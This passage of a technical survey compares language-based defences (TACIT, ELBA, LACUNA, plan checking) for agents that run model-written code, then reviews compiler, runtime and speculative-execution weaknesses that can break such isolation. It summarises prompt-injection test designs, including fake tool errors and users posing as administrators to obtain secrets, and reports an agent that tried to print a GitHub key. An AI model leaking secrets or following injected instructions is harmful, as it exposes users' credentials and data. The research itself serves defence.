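The first line requests the folder, and the second reads the file into a `Classified` wrapper. In the third, `map` puts an instruction in front of the text. The function passed to `map` only joins two pieces of text, which needs no capability, so it is pure and the compiler accepts it. `chat` sends the result to a second, local model that the user trusts with secrets, and returns the reply wrapped. The wrapped summary is data and holds no capability, so it may leave the block.

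The last line prints the summary to the user's terminal, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. A hidden instruction in a spreadsheet cell can distort the summary, but it never reaches the cloud model, and the local model has no tools to act on it.

Now suppose the agent tries to print the text from inside the wrapper:

```
sheet.map(text => println(text))
```

Printing requires an output capability, so the compiler lists that capability in the type of any function that prints. `map` accepts only functions whose types list no capabilities, so passing it a function that prints causes a type mismatch, and no part of the snippet runs. In their tests, Odersky and colleagues found an agent trying to print a GitHub key this way.

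An operating-system sandbox would have allowed both snippets, because it does not follow data inside a process.

### Leaks with and without typed protection

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. The simpler injections hid instructions in developer notes. Others faked tool errors that supposedly needed a password to fix, or contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. In 11 more trials, the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as a system administrator.

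Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Secure with wrapped secrets | Secure with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
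| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Typed protection stopped every leak, but the injections were not a demanding test of it because the models' training had already made them resist most of them. Without the types, 3 of the 240 injection trials leaked a secret, all with MiniMax. The other ten leaks came from malicious requests. The stronger evidence for TACIT is its design, in which the agent never holds the secret in plain text, so no prompt can make the agent repeat it.

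The protection did not reduce the agents' usefulness in this test. With wrapped secrets, Sonnet answered correctly in 99.2% of the injection trials, compared with 83.3% without, and MiniMax in 90.0%, compared with 88.3%. Sonnet's improvement probably has little to do with types. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their set-up caused it, since without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

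Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the data agents read while doing banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. In 963 trials with each of two models, one injection counted as successful. A user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker had put a recommendation for a second hotel into the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the injection counted as successful because the second hotel's name appeared in the output. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to AgentDojo's scoring, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is reasonable, although the attacker's recommendation still reached the user.

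The paper also compares TACIT on the same benchmark with CaMeL, an earlier defence that runs the program in a special Python interpreter, which tracks where each piece of data came from. It calls the two systems' task scores comparable. Some of the results fit that description, but with OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. On the Slack tasks, TACIT scored 48% and CaMeL 69%.

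### Task scores and retries

Odersky and colleagues tested whether a model does worse when it has to write typed Scala than when it makes ordinary tool calls. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs.

| Model | Tasks | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
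| gpt-oss-120b | Retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The customer-service scores rose slightly in every case. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed interface, which gives the model clearly structured results and useful error messages. The loss on software bugs was small, at five of the 300, and they suggest that coding tasks rely on shell commands that are awkward to express through the library.

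These scores measure how writing Scala affects the agents' performance, but not how keeping secrets affects it, because the customer-service functions return customer records as ordinary data with no `Classified` wrapper.

Depending on the model and task, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets failed to compile and needed a retry, with an average of 1.06 to 1.39 retries per failed snippet. Many errors were unrelated to security. For example, models often mishandled the dollar sign, which has a special meaning inside Scala text. Once the compiler had warmed up, checking a snippet took less than a second. That is far slower than starting a process in Singularity but short compared with the time the model takes to write the snippet, so it looks feasible for an agent to compile dozens of small programs a minute.

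### ELBA and simulated injections

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) puts the whole agent inside one typed language. The developer writes the application in Haskell and calls a function named `agent` wherever the model should act. The call includes a prompt and a list of functions the model may use, and the surrounding code determines the type the answer must have. The paper's system, ELBA, asks the model for a Haskell program of that type, checks it and runs it.

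A Haskell type limits which effects a program may have as well as what it returns. If the developer asks for a plain integer, such as the number of rows in a spreadsheet, the program can do any computation but cannot read or delete a file. If the task needs some effects, the developer defines a type that allows only those. Haskell also has features that bypass these limits, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell disallows them.

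A generated program may call `agent` again, for example to let the model process a search result before generating the next step. The second program must fit the type at the point of the call, so a subagent can never have more freedom than its parent.

In one application, the developer wanted a bibliography with only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes an entry to the file accepts only a special type, which the model's program can get from a DBLP lookup but cannot construct itself, so the program cannot add an invented entry. In 100 tasks, ELBA wrote 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. Some of that difference may come from using DBLP instead of the open web, though access to DBLP alone would not prevent invented entries.

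ELBA uses an existing Haskell library called LIO to handle secret and untrusted data. Every program has a label that records whose data has influenced it and who may see the results. When the program reads a web page, LIO updates the label to include the page's source. If the program then tries to send a message that its label doesn't allow, LIO stops it with an error.

LIO makes this check while the program runs. The Haskell compiler ensures beforehand that the program acts only through LIO's functions, but it doesn't determine whether any particular message will break the policy. A program in ELBA may therefore have already sent one permitted message when LIO refuses the next. TACIT's compiler, by contrast, rejects a leak from inside the wrapper before the code runs.

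Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which combine 21 user requests with 5 injections to make 105 attacks. All four models resisted every attack even with the policies switched off, so the standard attacks could not test whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues then simulated models that always give in to injections. Whenever a subagent received data that contained an injection, the modified system deleted the subagent's real task and left the data as its only instructions. They ran the benchmark seven times with each model, for 735 attacks per model.

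| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With policies, every attack failed. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent visited a fixed web address. But Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found no violation, since the visits neither revealed data nor led to a forbidden action.

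This is a better test of a defence than TACIT's injections, because it doesn't depend on how easily today's models can be tricked. It also shows that agents completed far fewer tasks with the policies on. Opus 4.7 completed 351 instead of 523, a fall of a third, and Opus 4.8 completed 44% fewer. The fall was similar without any attack, when Opus 4.7 completed 10 of the 21 user requests with policies and 18 without.

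The policies also block legitimate work. ELBA may stop a program from posting to a channel after it has read an untrusted web page, whether the user or the page asked for the post. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a strict filter is still useful where a person supervises the agent, because actions that pass can go ahead automatically and the person has to approve only the rest. Losing a third or more of tasks would be hard to accept in an agent that works alone.

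### LACUNA

Several of TACIT's developers also built LACUNA, which resembles ELBA but uses Scala. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to the model as a hole in a program. When execution reaches the hole, the model receives the surrounding source code and writes an expression to fill it. LACUNA inserts the expression into that code, compiles the result and runs it. The expression can use the variables and functions visible at that point and can contain further holes.

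The compiler accepts or rejects each expression as a whole. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return a number, but it writes a correct subtraction and then returns text. Python would carry out the subtraction before reaching the mistake. LACUNA runs none of the code, so the balance stays at 100.

LACUNA loads the new code into a program that is already running, which Singularity's sealed processes forbid. The code has passed the compiler, but it shares a process with the program that called the model, so only the language separates it from that program's data. Control over capabilities is optional, and unless the developer turns on capture checking and safe mode, the model's code can use reflection or start external programs.

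The compiler extension gave the expected result on about 400 test cases, each with a valid or invalid expression. Zhao and colleagues wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the extension behaves as intended but not that it would withstand an attacker. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions, the best of three small models answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that model wrote. Zhao and colleagues conclude that type checking did not reduce accuracy, but they did not run the same model without type checking.

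Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, where LACUNA did worse. With deepseek-v4-flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. They describe the results as "on par", which is hard to reconcile with solving about 55 fewer tasks. In the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. A weaker model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, had 89% of its code rejected in the telecom tasks and mostly made no progress.

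TACIT slightly improved scores on the same benchmark. The models and settings differed, so it isn't clear why the results diverge. One likely reason is that LACUNA requires the model to write code that manages the conversation as well as code that calls tools.

On AgentDojo, 8 injections succeeded in 1,898 trials across two models. LACUNA uses the compiler to restrict the model's code to the capabilities visible at the hole, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the protection depends on how tightly the developer limits those capabilities. If the spreadsheet and an email function are both visible, the model's code can combine them unless the developer has also wrapped the spreadsheet.

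### Checking a whole plan in advance

In ELBA and LACUNA, the model can read some data and then decide what to do next. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* proposes instead that the model write its whole plan before it reads any data. The agent carries out the plan only if it passes a checker. Meijer presents this as an extension of the bytecode verification that Java and .NET perform before they run a program.

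The plan is a list of tool calls in a restricted format, with names in place of data that the agent doesn't have yet. If the user asks for a summary of a spreadsheet, the plan might read the file, name the result, pass that name to a summarizing tool and return the summary. An instruction hidden in a cell can't add a step, because the plan is fixed before the file is read. It can still mislead the summarizing tool, so Meijer also uses conventional filters.

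An attacker can still corrupt the plan, because the model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions before writing it. For example, the attacker might write a tool description that instructs the model to always email a copy of the data to a certain address. The checker therefore checks the plan against data-flow policies. One of Meijer's policies forbids any data path from the tool that fetches email to the body of a message to someone outside the company. Existing program-analysis tools such as CodeQL can search a plan for such a path.

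Other properties need a mathematical proof, and the hard part is stating them correctly. Meijer imagines a user who wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and a model that plans to delete every text file because that is shorter. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, a theorem prover would accept this plan. The specification must also require that all other files remain, which logicians call a frame condition. People take such conditions for granted, so a developer could easily leave one out.

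Meijer reports no experiment and acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how advance planning affects an agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing ELBA with CaMeL, which, like Meijer's design, has the model write its program before it reads the data. With policies on and no attack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 Slack requests, depending on the model, and ELBA completed 8 to 10. With policies off, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 and ELBA 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again after reading data.

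Some requests don't suit a fixed plan. A user might ask an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, and the agent can't plan those steps before reading them. A plan can also depend on values that can't be determined before it runs, and Meijer accepts that some checks have to happen at run time, as array-bounds checks do in Java.

### Trust in the compiler and the process

The attackers in these experiments supplied text, and sometimes Scala code that had to pass the compiler. None supplied hostile machine code or a program written to exploit a compiler bug. The experiments therefore tested policies on data and effects while assuming the memory isolation that those policies depend on. Odersky and colleagues state that their capabilities require memory safety and strong type safety, since a snippet that could read arbitrary addresses could read the protected data without opening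 the `Classified` wrapper.

TACIT's trusted parts are the Scala compiler, the library, the runtime that executes the snippets and the local model that handles secrets. The compiler and the runtime are far larger than the reusable part of the library, which has only about 1,000 lines. Programmers can mark code in that part as "assumed safe", which exempts the code from safe mode and leaves them responsible for its correctness.

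Zhou and colleagues prove that if a language enforces a property for all well-typed programs, the property still holds when a model writes some of those programs. Because the proof assumes this enforcement, it doesn't cover bugs in the Haskell compiler or interpreter. For Scala, the basic type system behind capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a further argument.

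Odersky and colleagues also leave timing leaks out of scope. A pure function could take longer when a secret has a certain value, and an agent that measured the delay would learn one bit about the secret. External commands are a more practical gap, since the type system does not cover the programs on TACIT's approved list. Odersky and colleagues suggest approving commands such as `sbt`, a Scala build tool, and build tools generally run code from the project they build. If a snippet can also edit that project, the approved command could run code that no checker has examined.

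For security-critical deployments, they advise adding an operating-system sandbox around TACIT, which would also limit the damage from a bug in the runtime. That advice is worth following because capture checking is new. In February 2026, Scala's documentation still called it "highly experimental and unstable".

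## Errors in the checker, the compiler and the runtime

TACIT, ELBA and LACUNA all assume that their compilers and runtimes work correctly. This fourth condition matters more in a system without a hardware barrier. A bug in a compiler or runtime could let the spreadsheet plugin pass every check and still read the agent's password.

### What Singularity had to trust

An untrusted program on Singularity goes through the MSIL verifier and the ownership checker, then the Bartok compiler, and runs on a trusted runtime with a garbage collector. A mistake in any of these components, or in the kernel, can break the isolation.

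Hunt and Larus report that over 90% of the lines in Singularity's kernel are in Sing# and about 6% are in C++, mostly the kernel debugger and startup code. Small pieces of assembly language handle thread switches and interrupts. But a good deal of the Sing# code is in the unsafe variant of the language, which the verifier cannot check. The garbage collector makes up 48% of Singularity's unsafe code, and memory management and device access are the other large sources. These are the areas where the risk lies, but its size is unclear because Hunt and Larus don't say how much unsafe code there is in total.

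A garbage collector needs unsafe code because it turns objects back into raw memory, which a safe language normally forbids. If it frees an object that the plugin is still using, the runtime may put a different object in the same memory. The plugin's old reference then has the wrong type, and the plugin could read a number as a pointer. The escape from Pydantic's Monty interpreter began with a fault of this kind.

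Aiken and colleagues call the correctness of the language's implementation a "serious concern" and worry most about Bartok, a large compiler that heavily rearranges programs to make them faster. Hunt and Larus expect Bartok to contain bugs.

Suppose the plugin adds up a column of cells in a loop. The MSIL instruction that reads an array element includes a bounds test by definition, so the verifier is right to approve the program. The Bartok compiler may then remove the test to save time if it can show that the index never leaves the array. If a bug makes it remove a test that an unusual loop needs, the machine code can read past the end of the array, and in a shared address space the next bytes could belong to another program. A hostile author can study the compiler and write a program that triggers such a bug.

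A bug in the Bartok compiler can also cause the garbage collector to free memory that is still in use. Bartok produces tables that list where each object holds references, and if a table omits a location, the collector may free an object too early. Some of Singularity's collectors are generational, which means they examine new objects more often than old ones. They need a record of every new reference that the program stores in an old object, and they can also free an object too early if Bartok fails to insert the code that makes this record.

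### Checking the machine code instead

Singularity's designers planned to check the compiler's output so they would no longer have to trust the compiler itself. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys a safety rule. Finding such a proof can take a lot of computation, but checking it is mechanical. In typed assembly language (TAL), type annotations on the machine code serve as the proof.

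For the spreadsheet plugin, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Bartok compiles the bytecode and keeps track of types through every stage, where an ordinary compiler would discard them early on.
2. It outputs machine code with annotations, which state for example that a certain register holds a reference to an array when a block of instructions begins.
3. A separate checker goes through the instructions and works out how each one changes the types in the registers. It accepts a read from an array only if the code has already established that the index is in range.
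4. At every jump, the checker compares the current types with those that the destination's annotations require.
5. The system runs the program only if every instruction passes.

If Bartok wrongly removed a bounds test, the program would fail the third step. The plugin wouldn't install, which would inconvenience the user but do no harm. A false annotation doesn't help an attacker either, because it won't match the instructions. Aiken and colleagues argue that such a checker can be small and simple, and that its correctness is far easier to ensure than a compiler's. With such a checker, Singularity could also accept machine code produced by other compilers or written by hand.

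Designing the types was difficult because machine code works with concrete layouts, including the tables that a program uses to find an object's methods. Hunt and Larus explain that simple record types can make correct code fail the check or, worse, make the type system unsound, while very expressive types can make checking impossible to automate. Bartok used a type system designed to avoid both problems.

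The garbage collectors were harder still, because the team wanted to rewrite them as safe code and check them together with the plugin's code. This required a type system that could express proofs about the state of memory. When Hunt and Larus wrote their paper, the team had only a simple collector for a simplified processor.

### Verve

In *Safe to the Last Instruction* (2010), Yang and Hawblitzel presented Verve, a small operating system that carried out this plan. They verified every machine instruction that runs after the boot loader finishes, and believed Verve was the first operating system with mechanically verified type and memory safety.

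Verve has two layers. The upper layer contains the kernel and the applications, written in C#, which Bartok compiles to typed assembly language for a checker to examine. The lower layer, the Nucleus, contains everything that the type system can't express, including memory allocation, garbage collection and interrupt handling. It has 20 functions and about 1,400 machine instructions. Yang and Hawblitzel specified what must be true before and after each function runs, and an automatic theorem prover checked that the instructions satisfied these conditions. For example, an instruction that writes to memory needs a proof that the address is in the permitted region.

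Checking the whole Nucleus, with two garbage collectors, took 272 seconds. The design, implementation and verification took nine person-months in total. seL4 is a larger verified kernel that still relies on page tables to separate its applications. Its developers reported 20 person-years of research for their proofs.

Verve's proofs show that the Nucleus behaves correctly, but they show only that the kernel is type-safe, so the kernel could still schedule threads wrongly. The Nucleus therefore tests the kernel's state when an interrupt arrives and halts the machine if the state is wrong.

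Verve's trusted computing base excludes its compilers but includes the TAL checker, the theorem prover and its front end, the assembler, the linker, the tool that builds the boot disc, and the boot loader. The 1,185-line specification, which describes how the processor's instructions and the devices behave, also has to be correct. If it describes an instruction wrongly, the proofs apply to a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

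Yang and Hawblitzel report finding one safety bug when they ran the finished system. The garbage collector misread the return addresses on the stack because the linker had not corrected a table of addresses, even though the object file had passed the TAL checker. The bug was in a step that the proofs assumed was correct, so it exposed a gap in what they covered but no error in the proofs themselves.

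Verve could not have run an agent's tools. It had no standard .NET library because that library contained much unsafe code. It used one processor, ended a thread whenever an exception occurred, and couldn't load code while running. To run a program that a model had just written, Verve would have needed the TAL checker inside the running system. Yang and Hawblitzel left open whether to put the checker in the kernel or the Nucleus.

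### Java's Security Manager

Java was meant to contain hostile code on a far larger scale. Web browsers once downloaded small Java programs called applets and ran them on the user's machine. Type safety protected memory, and a component called the Security Manager controlled each applet's access to files and the network.

OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager, explains that Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so each sensitive library function could feasibly consult the Security Manager first. But the libraries then grew quickly. Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that over 1,000 methods eventually had to check permissions. Over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges temporarily, because even a request for the current time may have to read a file that the calling program isn't allowed to open.

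All of those methods belong to the trusted computing base. If a programmer forgets a check, or raises privileges for slightly too long, untrusted code gets access to a file without breaking any type rule. According to OpenJDK, some permissions also allowed a series of operations that were harmless individually but whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

Few developers used the Security Manager outside applets. It was slow and off by default, and Mullan and Buckley say that most applications that enabled it granted every permission to their own code. Since JDK 24, released in 2025, nobody can enable it. Mullan and Buckley advise developers to sandbox Java programs like native ones, with containers, hypervisors or operating system mechanisms. Microsoft's .NET, which uses the same bytecode as Singularity, no longer supports this kind of permission system either.

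The experience with Java counts against scattering permission checks through a huge library in the same process as the untrusted code. It doesn't count against type safety, since Java still verifies bytecode. Singularity's channels and WebAssembly's imported functions leave far fewer places for a mistake in those checks. Running model-written Java code inside an agent's process goes against the advice of Java's own maintainers.

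### The eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF verifier is closer to Singularity's approach, because it alone decides whether a program may run in the kernel's memory. *BeePL* (2025) cites several reports of logic errors that let unsafe programs pass, with consequences including corruption of kernel memory. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 cases in which developers of popular projects had changed their programs to satisfy the verifier, and nine of those changes were workarounds for bugs in the verifier.

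Most known eBPF vulnerabilities are outside the verifier, so even a perfect verifier would not have prevented them. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combined kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public vulnerability records. The largest group of faults was in the runtime, where programs share data structures and call kernel functions. Typical causes were badly timed concurrent access and objects freed at the wrong moment. The verifier and the compiler that produces the machine code had fewer faults. However, a count of faults understates the verifier's importance, because one error there can let a program do anything.

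A verifier can also work as designed and still let a leak through. *Heimdall* (2026) uses the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to translate existing eBPF programs into Rust and formally verifies the result. This work uncovered nine bugs in real programs that the kernel's verifier had accepted, and the programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed eight. In the worst case, a program copied about four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary programs with every file name it recorded. Some of the leaks came from reading uninitialized memory, which Rust's compiler rejects but the kernel's verifier deliberately allows in certain privileged monitoring programs.

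The verifier also rejects many safe programs, and researchers have turned to proof-carrying code to fix that. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes *u* bytes, the second may use the remaining 800 − *u*, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier stores only a separate range for each number. Its ranges allow the second record to start anywhere from byte 0 to byte 800 and to be up to 800 bytes long, so it calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

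A system called BCF lets the kernel use a solver that runs outside it. The kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the bounds check fails. The solver searches for a proof that the formula is contradictory, and a checker inside the kernel checks each step. The proof in this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, just as a TAL system doesn't have to trust the compiler.

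The kernel has to trust the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it when they tried to describe it formally. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, it accepted some steps without checking them, and it sometimes accessed memory out of bounds. The researchers showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. This weakens the argument that a small checker is easy to get right, because this one is small compared with an optimizing compiler and, without a proof of its correctness, its developers still made these mistakes.

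Cai and colleagues therefore wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved its logic correct in the proof assistant Lean. They also proved that the C version matches that logic, makes no memory errors and finishes in time proportional to its input. In a test on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted all those that the old checker accepted and 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It also rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. Keel still depends on the C compiler, a small program that prints the C code, the researchers' description of the kernel functions it calls, and the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula. If that formula is wrong, Keel will check a proof of the wrong claim.

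### V8's heap sandbox

V8, Google's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly, runs in Chrome and Node.js, so many agents that use Pyodide depend on it. V8 compiles scripts to machine code as they run, and attackers have often exploited logic errors in its compilers. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) points out that rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language would not solve this, because the unsafe code is the compiler's output.

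Google assumed that scripts would sometimes corrupt V8's memory and limited how far the damage could spread. V8 reserves one tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes) of addresses, called the heap sandbox, for the objects that scripts can use. These objects refer to one another by 40-bit offsets from the start of the sandbox, and a 40-bit offset cannot point past its end. References to anything outside go through a table that scripts cannot change. An attacker who controls the entire sandbox should therefore be unable to alter the rest of the process.

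But V8's trusted code constantly reads data from the sandbox and may mishandle corrupted data. To test this, Bars and colleagues built a tool called SbxBrk. They added a small routine before each instruction in V8 that might read from the sandbox. While V8 ran a test script, the routine flipped some bits in the data just before the trusted code read it, as an attacker might. The tool kept the changes that made V8 run code it hadn't run before and used them as starting points for further changes. Only memory corruption outside the sandbox counted as a security bug.

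No existing tool tested this boundary, so the researchers adapted Fuzzilli, Google's JavaScript testing tool, to write into the sandbox's memory and compared SbxBrk against it. Both tools ran for three days, ten times each, with 384 parallel workers. SbxBrk found six bugs, including the only one the adapted Fuzzilli found, and reached 16% more of V8's code paths. Over the whole study, SbxBrk found 19 bugs. Google has fixed 17, and the other two were duplicates.

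Many of the bugs were writes past the end of a buffer. Several were double fetches, in which trusted code reads the same value twice and assumes it has not changed in between. Singularity's rule that a sender loses access to a message after sending it would prevent double fetches between processes.

One bug appeared only when Bars and colleagues built V8 without optimization. The source code stored a number in the sandbox and then used it. An optimized build would probably keep a copy in a processor register, but the unoptimized build read the number back from the sandbox, where an attacker could have changed it. Bars and colleagues also compared two compiler versions released six months apart and found that 2.84% of the source lines that read memory did so a different number of times depending on the version. Updating the C++ compiler could therefore add or remove a sandbox vulnerability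 even if V8's source code stayed the same.

An attacker can exploit these 19 bugs only after corrupting the sandbox's memory, so none of them is a complete attack on V8 by itself.

### Wasmtime and AI bug-finding

Wasmtime, the runtime beneath Wassette and Willison's MicroPython sandbox, translates WebAssembly to machine code with a compiler called Cranelift. A bug in Cranelift can let a valid module escape its sandbox. *TrustMee* (2026), which describes a system that runs outside code in Wasmtime, lists two such bugs on x86 processors, from 2021 and 2023. In January 2026 the developers fixed a milder bug, in which the code for one arithmetic instruction could read memory outside the sandbox. According to NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64*, the module couldn't see the data unless Cranelift had another bug.

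In April 2026 Wasmtime's developers announced twelve vulnerabilities at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found eleven of them with AI language models. One group of AI agents searched for mistakes, mainly in the compilers and the runtime's unsafe Rust code, and the system then confirmed each suspected bug by reproducing it.

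| Where the fault was | Number | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, an alternative compiler | 4 | Escape from the sandbox, leaked host data, a crash of the host |
| Cranelift | 2 | Escape from the sandbox, a crash |
| Passing text between components | 3 | Reads or writes out of bounds, a crash of the host |
| Other parts of the runtime | 2 | Data leaking from one module to another, a crash of the host |

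The developers rated the two escapes critical, but neither affected a default installation. Wasmtime uses Winch only if someone selects it, as Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* notes. The Cranelift error occurred only on 64-bit ARM processors running modules with 64-bit memories. GCVE's *GHSA-jhxm-h53p-jm7w* (2026) adds that the error had no effect if Wasmtime's protections against Spectre, a family of processor leaks, were on, as they are by default. Wassette 0.4.0 uses a Wasmtime version that contains this error, so it depended on those settings.

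Wasmtime's developers were already unusually careful. They write it in Rust, test it continuously with random inputs and audit the libraries it uses. The AI tools still found eleven vulnerabilities in three weeks. They found most of these in the first week and none after the second, so they had probably found most of what they could, though a better model might find more. Attackers can run the same kind of search, so an agent is at risk if its developer updates the runtime only occasionally. The Wasmtime team now plans to require an AI search for vulnerabilities before giving any new feature its highest level of support.

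### What verified WebAssembly tools cover

Researchers had formally verified the part of Cranelift that contained the critical error. Their proofs cover its lowering rules, which determine how each operation in the compiler's internal code is translated into machine instructions. But a later Wasmtime release changed the rules and nobody updated the formal model, so the proofs applied only to an older version of the compiler. Once the team updated the model, the verifier flagged the same bug that the AI search had found. The developers now intend to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules.

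Even an up-to-date proof of those rules would not have covered Winch or the code that passes text between components, and those two accounted for seven of the eleven bugs.

VeriWasm, a research tool, examines a module's compiled machine code and rejects it if a memory access or jump could leave the sandbox. As with typed assembly language, checking the compiled code means that a compiler error leads to a rejected module instead of an escape. VeriWasm doesn't check the host functions that the module calls. WaVe, a research runtime, has machine-checked proofs that its host functions stay within the module's memory and permissions, but those proofs assume that the compiler translated the module correctly and that the operating system behaves as described.

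An agent platform could combine the two approaches. A checker like VeriWasm might have caught both of April's escapes if it had supported the affected compilers and processors. The platform would still depend on the checker's model of the processor being correct. Functions that the agent's developer adds, such as one that opens a spreadsheet and returns its cells, would need separate proofs.

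## Side channels and hardware faults

A checker can model every instruction correctly and still miss a leak, because such models usually describe what an instruction computes but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the processor's caches. The fifth condition for running tool code without hardware protection is therefore that the processor must not expose information that the language hides. Most fast processors do not meet this condition, because they run some instructions before determining whether the program should reach them.

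### Speculative execution

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If the program's next step depends on that value, a fast processor predicts which way the program will go, usually from what happened at the same point before. It then saves a copy of its registers and continues along the predicted path while the value is being fetched, which is called speculative execution. When the value arrives, the processor keeps the work if the prediction was right. Otherwise it restores the registers and takes the other path.

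Suppose the spreadsheet plugin reads an element of an array. The compiled code first compares the index with the array's length, as the language requires. If the processor has to fetch the length from main memory, it may predict that the index is in range and read the element before the comparison finishes. If the index is too large, that read goes past the end of the array and may load the agent's password. The processor then detects the wrong prediction and discards the result. No variable in the plugin holds the out-of-bounds value, so the plugin has obeyed the language's rules.

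But the discarded instructions may have changed the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and the processor does not undo those changes. If the forbidden value affected what went into the cache, a program can later infer something about the value by timing its own reads. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described this family of leaks and demonstrated it on Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors. One of the test programs was ordinary JavaScript that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

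Spectre became public more than ten years after the main papers on Singularity. Researchers already knew about ordinary timing leaks, which come from work a program is supposed to do. For example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right. TACIT's guarantees don't cover these leaks. Programmers can prevent many of them by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on the secrets it handles, as many cryptographic libraries do.

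A speculative leak comes from work that the program should never have done, and it can expose data that no code is using at the time, so rewriting a particular algorithm can't prevent it. Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, point out that speculative attacks leak the data itself, whereas ordinary side channels leak information about the data, such as which addresses a program used.

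### Google's argument against language-based confidentiality

After Spectre, Google's engineers tried to protect Chrome's V8 engine with language-level defenses alone. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) explains why they gave up on that approach.

Mcilroy and colleagues distinguish between architectural and microarchitectural state. The architectural state consists of the registers and memory that a program can access. The microarchitectural state also includes hidden details such as the contents of caches and the processor's prediction records. Many microarchitectural states can correspond to one architectural state, since the same registers and memory can go with a full cache or an empty one. They write this as a function *R* from microarchitectural states to architectural states.

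Suppose a program handles a secret bit and then erases it. The program ends in the same visible state φ whether the bit was 0 or 1, but the processor may end in different hidden states, μ₀ or μ₁, that both correspond to φ. The processor is working correctly, because correctness concerns only φ, as does a proof that the language is type-safe. But if the next operation takes longer from μ₀ than from μ₁, a program with a clock can recover the bit by timing that operation. This leak requires no bug, because caches and predictors are designed to make some operations faster than others.

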